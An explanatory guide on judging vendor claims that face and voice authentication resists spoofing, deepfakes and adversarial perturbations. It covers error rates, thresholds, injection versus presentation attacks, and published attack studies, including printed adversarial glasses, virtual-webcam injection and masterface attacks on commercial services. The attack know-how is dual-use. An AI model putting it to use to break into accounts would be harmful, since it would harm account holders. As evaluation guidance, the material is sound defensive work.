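# What evidence should be required before trusting a claim that face or voice authentication resists attack

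## How does a face or voice authentication system work, and where can it be attacked?

Face and voice authentication systems check whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing a new image or recording of them with one on file. People unlock phones with them, banks use them to let customers into their accounts, and some call centres use them to recognise callers. Like fingerprint and iris readers, they are biometric systems, which rely on traits of the body or behaviour instead of something a person remembers or carries.

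A password protects an account because other people don't know it, but biometric characteristics such as faces and voices are not secrets. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can get a facial image by taking a picture. This document, numbered SP 800-63B-4, contains the authentication rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for government systems. A face or voice login therefore has to tell a person apart from a copy of that person. Vendors claim that their products resist spoofing (photos, masks and recordings), deepfakes (synthetic faces and voices from neural networks) and adversarial perturbations (changes to an input that an attacker computes to make a model give the output the attacker wants). To judge any of these claims, one has to know where the false sample enters the system and what defenses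 could stop it there.

### One login, step by step

Suppose a customer opens a banking app and claims to hold an account. At enrolment, the app took a reference, either a sample of her face or numbers derived from one, which her phone or the bank stores. When someone proves their identity from home to open a new account, the reference is typically the portrait on a passport or driving licence. Attackers can also target enrolment, and *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) notes that an attacker who gets past it puts every later login to that account at risk.

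The login starts with capture, when a camera takes a picture or short video, or a microphone records a phrase. The operator often does not own this sensor. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a call centre, where each caller picks their own phone and the designer of the voice system has no control over it.

The app then checks the quality of the sample and asks for another try if the room is too dark or the line too noisy. This check affects the error rates, because a system that throws out poor samples makes fewer mistakes on the ones it keeps.

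The system then uses presentation attack detection (PAD) to try to tell a live person from a photo, mask or recording. Vendors often sell PAD as liveness detection, but that term strictly covers only methods that look for signs of life, such as a pulse, or for the right reaction to a prompt. Other PAD methods look for traces of the fake itself. Most PAD methods produce a score and compare it with a cut-off.

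A neural network then turns the sample into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. The network has been trained to produce embeddings that are close together for two pictures of the same person and further apart for pictures of different people. The comparator measures how close the new embedding is to the reference embedding and returns a similarity score.

No two captures of a face or voice are identical, so the system cannot demand a perfect match the way a password check does. It needs a threshold, a score above which it accepts. With PAD in the chain there are two thresholds, and in the simplest arrangement the system lets the customer in only if

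similarity score > match threshold, and PAD score > PAD threshold.

Some products run PAD after the comparison, or combine the two scores. Either way, the system has to handle the rightful person, a different person showing their own face, and someone presenting a fake. Kinnunen and colleagues object to the common practice of evaluating PAD and the comparator separately, because good scores on each don't guarantee that the whole system performs well. They cite earlier work in which the PAD component that scored best alone did not always protect the comparator best.

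### Two error rates and one threshold

The login above is an example of verification, in which the system compares one new sample with one stored reference to test a claimed identity. In identification, the system searches many references to find out whose sample it has. The difference matters when reading a vendor's numbers. A comparator that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 may seem safe for a login, but a search through 10,000 strangers would produce one false match on average.

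Verification has two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly judges a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between people and their own references that it wrongly judges a non-match. Raising the similarity threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. The example below uses invented numbers for a vendor that runs 10,000 comparisons between different people and 1,000 between people and their own references, scoring similarity from 0 to 1.

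| Match threshold | False matches in 10,000 | FMR | False non-matches in 1,000 | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.01% | 40 | 4% |

All three rows use the same neural network. By changing only the threshold, the vendor can advertise an FMR a hundred times lower, but the system then rejects eight times as many legitimate customers. An FMR therefore means little without the FNMR at the same threshold. Temoshok and colleagues require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend an FNMR below 5%, both with a fixed threshold, so the last row would barely meet both.

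Some test reports use related measures. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies authentication products, uses a false accept rate and a false reject rate, both calculated per transaction. A transaction can include several attempts, which gives a stranger several chances to match, so a false accept rate and an FMR with the same value don't describe equally strict systems.

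### Where a false sample gets in

The international framework standard ISO/IEC 30107-1, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), includes a diagram that marks nine points where someone can attack a biometric system. Two of them cover nearly everything vendors mean by spoofing and deepfakes.

Arrow 1 points at the sensor. In a presentation attack, someone shows or plays something false, such as a printed photo, a silicone mask, or a recording from a loudspeaker, to a camera or microphone that is working properly. The ISO/IEC 30107 series, the basis for PAD testing, covers only this kind of attack. It explicitly excludes sensor replacement and the protection of the link between the sensor and the rest of the system.

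Arrow 2, just behind the sensor, marks injection attacks, in which the attacker replaces the captured sample with false data before the system extracts features from it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early working draft of a standard on these attacks, describes two methods. The attacker either gets the app to accept a fake capture device, such as software that imitates a webcam, or swaps the data on its way from the real device. Both methods require some control over the phone or computer, which attackers usually have when they log in from their own device. Measures against these attacks are called injection attack detection (IAD).

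The other arrows mark attacks deeper in the system. NIST's *Measuring Strength of Authentication* (2015) has a similar but more detailed diagram with eleven attack points, including overriding the comparator, changing the score, swapping the stored reference and altering the final decision. These are real risks, but they are mostly ordinary computer security problems. Newton and Soutar, in *Strength of Authentication for Biometrics*, note that core controls such as encryption and mutual authentication can deal with many of them.

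The claim "we stop deepfakes" could be true of one attack and false of another, because "deepfake" describes how somebody made the false sample, not how it reaches the system. An attacker with a deepfake video of the account holder could play it on a tablet in front of the phone's camera. This is a presentation attack, and presentation attack detection (PAD) may detect the glare or pixel pattern of the screen. If the attacker instead feeds the same file to the app through a virtual webcam, there is no screen, so PAD that relies on those traces has none to detect.

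Adversarial perturbations can also arrive by presentation or injection. An attacker can present one by wearing glasses printed with a computed pattern or playing a computed sound through a loudspeaker, or inject one by altering the pixel or audio values in a file. A printed pattern has to still work after printing and under different lighting and head angles. An injected perturbation reaches the software much as the attacker computed it, though compression may still damage it. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* lists physical adversarial attacks separately from presentation and injection. That is reasonable for a checklist, but tests are easier to judge if perturbation is treated as a technique and classified by its route and purpose. A perturbation can raise the similarity score, or raise the PAD score so that a fake passes as live, and testing for one of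 these effects does not test for the other.

### What the attacker knows and can spend

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure and trained parameters, and can compute directly which change to an input moves the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A black-box attacker who sees the similarity score after each try can tell whether the last change helped, while one who sees only "accepted" or "try again" learns much less per attempt.

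An attack's success therefore depends partly on the number of attempts, which operators can limit. Under the rules of Temoshok and colleagues, a biometric system with adequate PAD may allow ten failures in a row before it imposes delays of at least 30 seconds, and 100 in total before it switches biometric login off. An attack that needs thousands of queries to the victim's account would reach that limit early. The limit does much less against an attacker who practises on their own account or a local copy of the software, and tries the victim's account only once the attack is ready.

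A threat model puts all of this in writing: what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. An attacker targeting a login usually wants to impersonate a particular customer. Other people attack biometric systems to avoid being recognised, which calls for a different defence. A threat model also shows what its writers have left out. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* concentrates on presentation and injection attacks and assumes that other engineering protects the app and the server. That is a fair assumption for a research paper, but a bank that relies on the results has to check whether it holds in its own system.

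### Why a low false match rate is no evidence against an attacker

Vendors like to quote the false match rate (FMR), which laboratories measure with zero-effort impostors, people who claim somebody else's identity but present their own unaltered face or voice. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 is therefore not the odds of a break-in. Laboratories often don't stage the impostor attempts, and instead compare each volunteer's sample with other volunteers' references.

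Temoshok and colleagues specify that their 1-in-10,000 requirement applies to zero-effort attempts, and they restrict the use of biometrics partly because the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks". They allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator such as a phone or security key, require PAD for face recognition, and prohibit voice comparison. FIDO Alliance also warns that its false accept rate does not measure how a product behaves under a dedicated attack.

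Newton and Soutar proposed a way of scoring the strength of biometric logins that shows how large the gap can be. For an attacker who has no copy of the victim's face, they take the chance of success to depend on FMR × the PAD error rate, where the PAD error rate is the share of presentation attacks that PAD lets through. For a targeted attacker, who has a copy, they replace the FMR with 1 − FNMR, which is the rate at which the real customer matches. (They then weigh the effort that the attack takes, in time, knowledge and resources, against the result.)

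For the strictest row of the invented table and a PAD component that misses 5% of attacks, the first product is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. The second is 0.96 × 0.05, or about 1 in 21. Loosening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 multiplies the first figure by a hundred but barely changes the second. Nearly all the protection against the targeted attacker comes from PAD, which the FMR does not measure.

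This rough model assumes that PAD and the comparator fail independently, and that a copy matches as well as the original. Poorly made masks match less well, so a strict threshold stops some of them, but finding out how many requires making masks and testing them.

### The parts of a testable claim

The claim "Our face login resists deepfakes" is too vague for a laboratory to disprove. A laboratory could check a more specific claim, such as the following invented example. Version 4.2 of the app, running on two named phone models at its default thresholds, accepted 3 of 300 deepfake videos that testers injected through a virtual camera. The testers knew which PAD product the app used but had no access to its model, and they had ten working days and ten attempts per account. At the same thresholds, the app rejected 7% of legitimate logins.

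The claim specifies the system and version because a test result applies only to the system that was tested. Testers call that system the target of evaluation, and the FIDO Alliance requires it to include everything from capture to decision. A new network, a different camera or a lower threshold makes it a different target.

A well-defined claim of resistance specifies the attack class, such as injected deepfakes, so that nobody reads it as covering masks or perturbations. It includes the attacker's knowledge and budget, because an attack that succeeds 3 times in 300 after ten days of black-box work could succeed 200 times in 300 for someone with access to the model. It also gives the number of successes out of total attempts for the whole system, not just for presentation attack detection (PAD). For presentation attacks, the standard whole-system measure is the impostor attack presentation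 accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks of one kind that the system accepts.

The last part is the rate at which the system rejects honest users, which vendors have an obvious reason to leave out. Any system can stop every attack by rejecting everybody. The rate has to cover the whole system, since an honest user must pass PAD as well as the comparison. If the comparator rejects 4% of honest users and PAD wrongly flags 3% as attacks, about 7% fail overall, assuming the two errors are independent. The rate must also be measured at the same thresholds as the attack test. Otherwise a vendor could test attacks at a strict setting and honest users at a lenient one, then report two good numbers that no single configuration of the product achieves.

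## Why does robustness measured on image classifiers not carry over to biometric systems?

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns image classifiers, neural networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A vendor who calls its face or voice network adversarially robust may be relying on a method, or even a robustness figure, from that research. But an attacker trying to pass a login check faces a different problem under different limits. Some of these differences help the attacker and others help the defender, so simply adjusting a classifier result up or down does not give a biometric one.

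### The two attacks as formulas

In the standard attack on a classifier F, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y, and looks for a small change δ that produces any other label:

find δ such that F(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Under one widely used norm, ε = 8/255 means no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, instead define the problem as finding the smallest change that switches the label. Either way, a classifier counts as robust if most test images keep their correct label under attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found roughly these rules in well over fifty papers on defences.

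A verification system has no list of labels. To get into a victim's account, the attacker has to solve this instead:

find x′ such that s(f(x′), r) > τ.

Here f is the embedding network, r is the embedding of the victim's reference, s is the similarity score and τ is the threshold. Researchers often add the classifier's size limit, as *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) does in its benchmark of 15 ordinary face models. But the attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit to get in.

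The two formulas can give different results for the same image. Suppose an attacker alters her photo so that it scores 0.55 against her own reference and 0.41 against the victim's. A classifier that picks the closest person still labels her correctly and passes its robustness test, but a login with a threshold of 0.40 lets her in as the victim.

The attack algorithms also have to change. One of the strongest attacks on classifiers, by Carlini and Wagner, uses the raw scores that a classifier computes for each label, and a face matcher has no such scores. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that images made with this attack to fool a classifier were not very effective against face verification. Yang and colleagues rewrote the attack to use the distance between embeddings, and it was then the strongest in their tests where the attacker had full access to the models.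 If a vendor runs a classifier attack unchanged, a low success rate may reflect a poor choice of attack rather than a robust system.

### Impersonation and evasion

An attacker may want the system to accept them as a particular other person (impersonation) or to fail to recognise them (evasion, also called dodging or obfuscation). An intruder at a login needs impersonation. Evasion matters when a system checks whether someone is already in its database, for instance to stop them opening a second account under a new name.

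A small invented example shows how differently the threshold affects the two. Many face systems use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings and runs from −1 to 1. For embeddings of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Suppose embeddings have three numbers instead of a few hundred, and the customer's reference is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Today her face gives (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), and an impostor's unaltered face gives (0.28, 0, 0.96).

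genuine score = 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60

impostor score = 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.96 ≈ 0.17

With a threshold of 0.40, the system accepts the customer, whose similarity score is 0.60, and rejects the impostor, whose score is 0.17. The impostor has to raise his score by 0.23 to get in, which would still leave it well below the customer's. If the customer wanted to evade recognition, she would have to lower her score by 0.20. Raising the threshold to 0.50 increases the change the impostor needs to 0.33 and reduces the change the customer needs to 0.10.

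Real data show the same effect on evasion. *How Private is Private?* (2026) tested methods that disguise faces from matchers. One method succeeded on 0.2% of faces when the matcher allowed one false accept in 100 comparisons, and on 3.3% when it allowed one in 10,000. Making a product safer against intruders can therefore make it look worse against evasion, and vice versa.

A model's resistance to evasion does not reliably predict its resistance to impersonation. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a model that classified faces into 100 known people. When the attacker knew the training data but not the network's structure, small pixel changes achieved evasion in 92% of cases, but impersonation in only 25%, according to the paper's appendix. Yet Yang and colleagues, who describe impersonation as generally harder, needed a smaller typical change for impersonation than for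 evasion on 14 of their 15 models, using their strongest attack with full access to the model. This is probably due in part to how they set the threshold for accepting a match. They chose the value that gave each model its best accuracy on a standard test set, and for one model this works out at a cosine similarity of only 0.19, so an impostor's score does not have to rise far to be accepted.

Impersonation and evasion rates may not be comparable even within one paper. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) allowed changes of 16/255 for impersonation but 8/255 for evasion. A defence against one may also not stop the other. In *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020), Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath trained a matcher that held up fairly well against impersonators wearing computed patterns but caught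 only about a quarter of evasion attempts. Evasion results are at best background for a claim that a login system resists attack.

### Strangers, references and thresholds

An image classifier only has to handle the categories in its training data, but a bank's face matcher has to handle customers who were not in its training data. This seems to help attackers, at least those who wear something to fool the system. Tong and colleagues tested evasion attacks built without any knowledge of the target. Computed patterns on eyeglass frames worked in 23% and 13% of cases on two systems that classified known people, and in 79% and 54% on two that compared people who were not in the training data. Small pixel changes worked less often on the second pair of systems, in 26% and 55% of cases compared with 40% and 83% on the first. The comparison is rough because the photos also differed between the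 two settings, but it is enough reason to ask whether the people in a robustness test were also in the training data. Arvinte and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data of any of their networks.

Someone attacking a classifier only has to choose a label, but the formula for verification contains the victim's reference, r, which is stored on the victim's phone or the bank's server. An attacker without r has to target another photo or recording of the victim. This helps the defender, but probably not by much, because developers train the network to give similar embeddings for two photos of the same person. When Arvinte and colleagues targeted an imperfect computer reconstruction of the reference, the attack worked almost as well as when they targeted the real one. Their reconstruction started from the reference itself, though, so an attacker with only an old holiday photo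 would have a harder time. Testers who get the exact reference represent a somewhat stronger attacker than most customers will face, but it is reasonable for a test to err in that direction.

The operator of a login can also tighten the match threshold, which helps the defender, while an ordinary classifier picks the label with the highest score. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false match rate (FMR) at the threshold used in the test. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods for altering photos to fool face recognition and found that ten used the same four thresholds, copied from paper to paper since 2021. Those thresholds should have given an FMR of 1%, but on uncropped photos they gave 2.3% to 5.4%, which made impersonation look easier than it was. Setting them correctly cut two published impersonation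 success rates by more than half.

Even a correct 1% is a hundred times looser than the 1 in 10,000 that Temoshok and colleagues require. Impersonation rates published at such settings may overstate the danger to a strict product, but they may also understate the danger to a lenient one, so a vendor shouldn't be able to dismiss them by citing a threshold that customers can lower. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), a study of logins based on brain signals, sensibly reports attack results over a range of thresholds.

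### Video, cameras and attempt limits

Classifier tests usually use single still images, but a login may record several seconds of video and ask the person to turn their head or read out some digits. Such a challenge helps the defender because the attacker has to fake the right response in real time.

Checking several video frames can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how the product combines the results. Suppose an attack fools the system in 20% of frames, and the frames are independent. If the product accepts a login when any one of ten frames passes, the attack succeeds 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. If all ten frames must pass, it succeeds about once in ten million tries. Real frames are not independent, because the face, lighting and camera barely change between them, so the actual effects would be in the same direction but less extreme. Tong and colleagues found that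 a computed eyeglass pattern made for one photo achieved evasion in 99% of cases on one system, but only 23% when a single pattern had to work on photos of 20 different people. Frames of one person vary much less than photos of 20 people, so the success rate should drop less when one pattern has to work across a video.

A success rate per frame is not a success rate per login. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) disturbed cameras during 8-second clips of 50 people, and counted the attack as successful on a person if the share of frames that failed to match rose at all. That is a fair way to detect an effect on the camera, but a bank can't use it to work out how many logins would have gone differently.

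The steps that prepare a face image for the network also damage perturbations. Deployed systems typically find the face, shift and scale it so that the eyes and mouth land in standard positions, and crop it. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which such alignment raised one model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%. Parlayıcı and colleagues applied these steps to photos that researchers would normally feed in whole. The evasion rate of a standard attack, initially 54.8%, fell by 30.5 percentage points. The rate for an attack that relied on coarser patterns, initially 92.9%, fell by only 6.9 points.

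Much of this apparent protection disappears once the attacker knows about the steps. Including alignment in the calculation of the perturbation raised the attack's success by 24 to 58 points on a commercial system and on face models that were not used to build the attack. The attacker's losses were also limited to evasion. At correctly set thresholds, there was no clear drop for impersonation, which is the attack that matters for a login.

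In voice systems, loudspeakers, room echo and telephone codecs, which compress speech by discarding part of the signal, can all weaken an attack. An attack played over the air has to work despite distortion from the loudspeaker and the room, and an attack on a call centre has to work after codec compression, even if the attacker feeds the sound straight into the line. Tests on clean audio files cover neither case. But codecs are public standards, so attackers can practise on them, and a vendor should have to show that the codec still weakens attacks developed with that practice.

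A researcher can send a classifier as many images as they like, but limits on login attempts protect against attacks that use the system's responses to refine the next attempt. Tong and colleagues left out these query attacks, which need many online probes, and used transfer attacks instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target, so they don't need to test it on the victim's account first. Transfer may be less reliable between face models than between image classifiers, since Yang and colleagues found that face models rely on different regions of the same image, whereas classifiers tend to rely on similar ones.

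Attempt limits also let an attacker try more than once. Temoshok and colleagues allow ten tries before delays begin, so an attack that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the tries are independent. The figure is lower if the attacker repeats exactly the same fake, because the tries are then not independent. A tester can measure the actual rate by using all the attempts that the product allows and counting accounts unlocked, not just samples accepted.

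### Why invisibility is usually the wrong limit

The limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the classifier formula is usually meant to keep the change too small for a human to notice. Most remote logins have no human watching, so an attacker with a stolen phone can wear conspicuous glasses, or present an image that doesn't look like a face at all, as long as the software accepts it.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stolen smartphone, where the attacker can present any input they can physically produce. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling case. Even where guards watch a camera at an entrance, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, because the guards never saw the attacker's undisguised face and can't compare the disguise with it.

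A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but produces a large norm for most images. Some attacks also have no starting image to measure a change from. The attacker in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) creates a face from scratch, so a claim of robustness to changes up to 8/255 doesn't apply.

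Looking natural sometimes helps an attack. Bank staff may review rejected or doubtful applications, and *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) measures how closely its altered images resemble the originals because close resemblance helps them pass human inspection. Presentation attack detection (PAD) may also reject a large, strange change and miss a small one. The limit then depends on what PAD and the quality check let through, so testers have to measure it rather than assume a fixed ε. Some defence research already goes beyond small pixel changes. *StyleAT* (2026), for example, also trains face matchers against broader edits to the image.

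Small-norm tests are still informative when a product fails them. A product that an attacker can fool with pixel changes of 8/255 is vulnerable, because a real attacker may make those changes or much larger ones. A pass shows only that a particular small set of inputs didn't fool the product, and a real attacker can use inputs outside that set.

### Why component results don't multiply

A classifier test involves one network, but a login attack usually has to get past presentation attack detection (PAD), the comparator and perhaps other checks with the same sample. This helps the defender, but testing the components separately doesn't show by how much.

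Suppose testers make 100 attacks, of which 60 fool the matcher and 50 fool PAD. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives the correct share that would get through, 30%, only if fooling one component makes an attack neither more nor less likely to fool the other.

At one extreme, all 50 attacks that fool PAD are among the 60 that fool the matcher, and 50 get through. At the other, the two groups overlap as little as possible. Forty attacks fail against the matcher, so at most 40 of the 50 that fool PAD can fall outside the matcher's 60. At least 10 still fool both. In general, if a and b are the two success rates, then

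max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(a, b).

So the component results are compatible with anything from 10% to 50%. Adding a third check that 70% of attacks fool widens the range to 0–50%.

An attack that fools the matcher could plausibly be more likely to fool presentation attack detection (PAD) as well, or less likely. A very good mask may look both alive and like the victim, and so fool both. A perturbation that raises the similarity score may leave traces that PAD detects. An attacker who knows about both components will look for samples that fool both, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*. In that paper, 61.3% of attacks fooled one matcher, 41.0% fooled one PAD model and 29.1% fooled both. If the two outcomes were independent, about 25.1% would have fooled both.

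Newton and Soutar's rough model multiplies separate rates in the same way. The result isn't good enough evidence for a product, because the vendor's estimate could be too high or too low by a large factor. To measure the joint rate, testers have to send each attack through the complete system and count how many it accepts.

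## What have attacks on face recognition shown?

Researchers have been fooling face recognition models for a decade. It is much less clear how often their attacks would open a customer's account, because most experiments leave out something a real login has, such as presentation attack detection (PAD), a live camera or a limit on attempts.

### Printed glasses and the attacker's knowledge

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) described an early attack in which a person could mislead a face recognition network by wearing eyeglass frames printed with a computed pattern. This showed that a perturbation can work on a physical object in front of a camera. The networks were VGG, an older type, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

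In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues used simulated versions of these glasses, along with other attacks, to find out which kind of knowledge helps an attacker most. They attacked five networks, each trained to recognise the same 100 people, using one test photo per person. The attacker knew nothing, only the training photos, only the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged), or both. Attackers who lacked full knowledge used transfer attacks. These are some of the success rates for evasion:

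| Target and attack | Nothing | Training photos | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| FaceNet, stickers on the face | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| ArcFace101, glasses | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| ArcFace50, small pixel changes | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

When attackers could change only part of the face, knowing the network's architecture helped them far more than knowing its training photos. Knowing the architecture mattered much less for small changes across the whole image, which transferred well to most of the networks anyway.

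The architecture may have seemed so valuable for another reason. Tong and colleagues made each target by further training a publicly available model. An attacker who knew the architecture probably started from the same public model, and so also had many of the target's trained parameters. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's network started from a public model. If it did, a test that keeps that model from the attacker is too easy to pass.

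The study used software to draw the glasses or stickers onto the photos, so nobody wore them. Tong and colleagues argue that this makes the attacks stronger than real ones, since printing and camera angles don't affect digital attacks.

### Fooling the matcher and PAD together

*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) describes a joint attack that is closer to a real login, because the altered image has to get past PAD as well as the matcher. The test used 1,000 pairs of images of different people. In each pair, the attacker's image was a photo of a spoof, which PAD should reject, and the victim's was a photo of a live face. The attacker computed the changes on substitute models and then tried them on three other matchers.

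Eight earlier attacks fooled these matchers in 21% to 44% of cases, but no more than 1.5% of the images fooled both the matcher and PAD. The new attack fooled both in 27% to 29% of cases with one PAD model and in 53% to 59% with another. The attacker seems to have used the second PAD model to compute the changes to the images, so the lower range is a better guide to how the attack would perform against an unfamiliar PAD model.

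The researchers also added the parts of their attack one at a time. Improving only the part that targets the matcher left the joint success rate at 1.2% to 1.5%. Adding a part that targets PAD raised it to about 14%, and balancing the two raised it to the final 27% to 29%. A vendor who tested the same system with the earlier attacks could have truthfully reported a success rate below 2%, but that figure would have applied only to attackers who ignored PAD.

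The experiment doesn't give a success rate against any product. The altered images went to the models as files, not through a camera, so the attack most closely resembles injection. A product might stop it with injection attack detection (IAD), or with PAD that examines a whole video. But a vendor can't assume that adding PAD stops adversarial perturbations, because an attacker can compute a perturbation that fools PAD too.

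### A competition and a fixed test suite

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) ran a competition for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. Teams could enter a detector, which had to tell altered photos from clean ones, or a matcher, which had to keep working on altered photos. The organisers gave teams examples of ten attacks to train on, then tested the entries with four attacks, three of them new to the teams. The matcher test had 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts, all on still images.

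The organisers ranked matchers by the following score:

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate).

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are equal. The winner had an EER of 25.93% under attack and an attack success rate of 30.84%, so its score was (1 − 0.2593) × (1 − 0.3084), or about 0.51.

That score is of little use for judging login security because it mixes impersonation with evasion. The two impersonation attacks succeeded against the winner in 6.1% and 19.8% of cases. The winner did worst against crude evasion attacks, which wouldn't help an intruder. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face worked 71% of the time, and corrupting the pixel values worked 82% of the time.

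The winning matcher was also much less accurate than a commercial one should be. Its EER on clean photos was 4.11%, so at the EER threshold it would accept about one stranger in 24 without any attack. Its impersonation rates could be quite different at the 1-in-10,000 FMR that Temoshok and colleagues require.

The best detector missed only 0.19% of altered photos and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. A variant missed slightly fewer altered photos, 0.16%, but flagged 17% of clean ones. Another entry had no false alarms because it flagged no photos at all. A detector could also do well on average but poorly on a new attack. One gave a random altered photo a higher suspicion score than a random clean one 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this fell to 77.3% when the alteration was the black grid.

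The organisers computed the gradient-based attacks, including both impersonation attacks, on a single public ArcFace model and did not adapt them to the entries. The winning matcher blurred each image before comparing it, which disrupted some of these attacks. The competition didn't test whether an attacker who knew about the blur could get around it.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, offer RobFace, a ready-made, fixed set of altered photos that a bank could run through a vendor's matcher without seeing inside it. The set covers small pixel changes, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For the glasses test, they made about 600,000 altered pairs from 6,000 originals and kept the 2,334 whose results on known models best matched those of a full attack, which searches for new changes against each model.

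On nine research models, the correlation between the success rates of RobFace's fixed tests and those of a full attack ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, and RobFace was over 200 times faster. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the two success rates are similar. Suppose a full attack fools three models 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and the fixed tests fool them 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The correlation is 1, but the fixed tests succeed less than half as often as the full attack on every model.

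A vendor could also train its product on the published photos. Zhang and Sun therefore let the tester select a different set using a secret random number. This stops a vendor from memorising the test, but the photos still aren't attacks designed for that vendor's product. RobFace is most useful for comparing versions of a product. If a new version does worse than the old one, the vendor should find out why. But a good score isn't evidence that the product would resist an attacker who has studied it.

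### Attacks on commercial services

Many companies rent a face matcher, such as Amazon Rekognition, and pay per comparison. An attacker can rent the same service and practise on it without using up any attempts on the victim's account.

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, studied an attacker who does this without a photo of the victim and without knowing the login's threshold. A matcher scores some faces as similar to many others, because embeddings are not spread evenly. The attacker looks for a small set of faces that together match as many people as possible. Earlier follow-up studies had found that such faces did no better than those of ordinary strangers against modern matchers. In the 2026 study, when the attacker could query the same service as the target, these faces did 2 to 8 times better at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and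 1.75 to 9.5 times better at 1 in 100,000.

These multiples apply to attackers with 5 to 30 attempts. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an ordinary stranger with 30 independent attempts would get in about 0.3% of the time. An attack that did eight times better would still succeed only 2.4% of the time, so it is a poor way to break into one particular account. It is more worrying for a bank whose attacker will take any account, because trying 1,000 accounts would give about 24 break-ins instead of 3. Preparing the attack cost at most $100 in fees. However, Paik and colleagues' model of a login has no PAD. The attacker submits an image and learns whether the system accepts it.

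In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), an attack that creates faces to match particular people worked even at strict thresholds. At high-security settings, it succeeded in 33% to 89% of cases on three open models whose internals the attacker didn't know. Its highest success rate on Amazon's face comparison service appears to be 63.5%. The researchers also repeated an earlier attack on that service and got a different result from the published one. They suspect Amazon had changed the model or the interface. Findings about a rented service can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing.

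Other results on commercial services are hard to turn into break-in rates. *Flux-Guard* (2026) tested altered photos on Face++ and Aliyun and reported average confidence scores. If a login accepts scores above 80, ten attacks that all score 75 will fail. Ten attacks that average only 70 can still succeed half the time, if five score 95 and five score 45. A bank therefore can't tell from the average alone which product is safer.

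Confidence scores can also mean different things on different services. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that no pair of strangers in their sample scored above 10 on Amazon Rekognition, so they couldn't find a single threshold that would give a false match rate of 1%, the rate that much of this research uses. An attack that raises a stranger's score to 40 makes the stranger look far more like the victim than chance would, but it still fails if the operator's threshold is 80.

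Attacks on open models can have the opposite problem, a threshold so low that some strangers match without any attack. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), unaltered photos matched the target 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% for one combination of model and photos. *DiffAttack* (2026) set its verification thresholds at a false accept rate of 1%. Readers should check how often unaltered photos match before judging an attack's success rate.

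### Attacks in front of a camera

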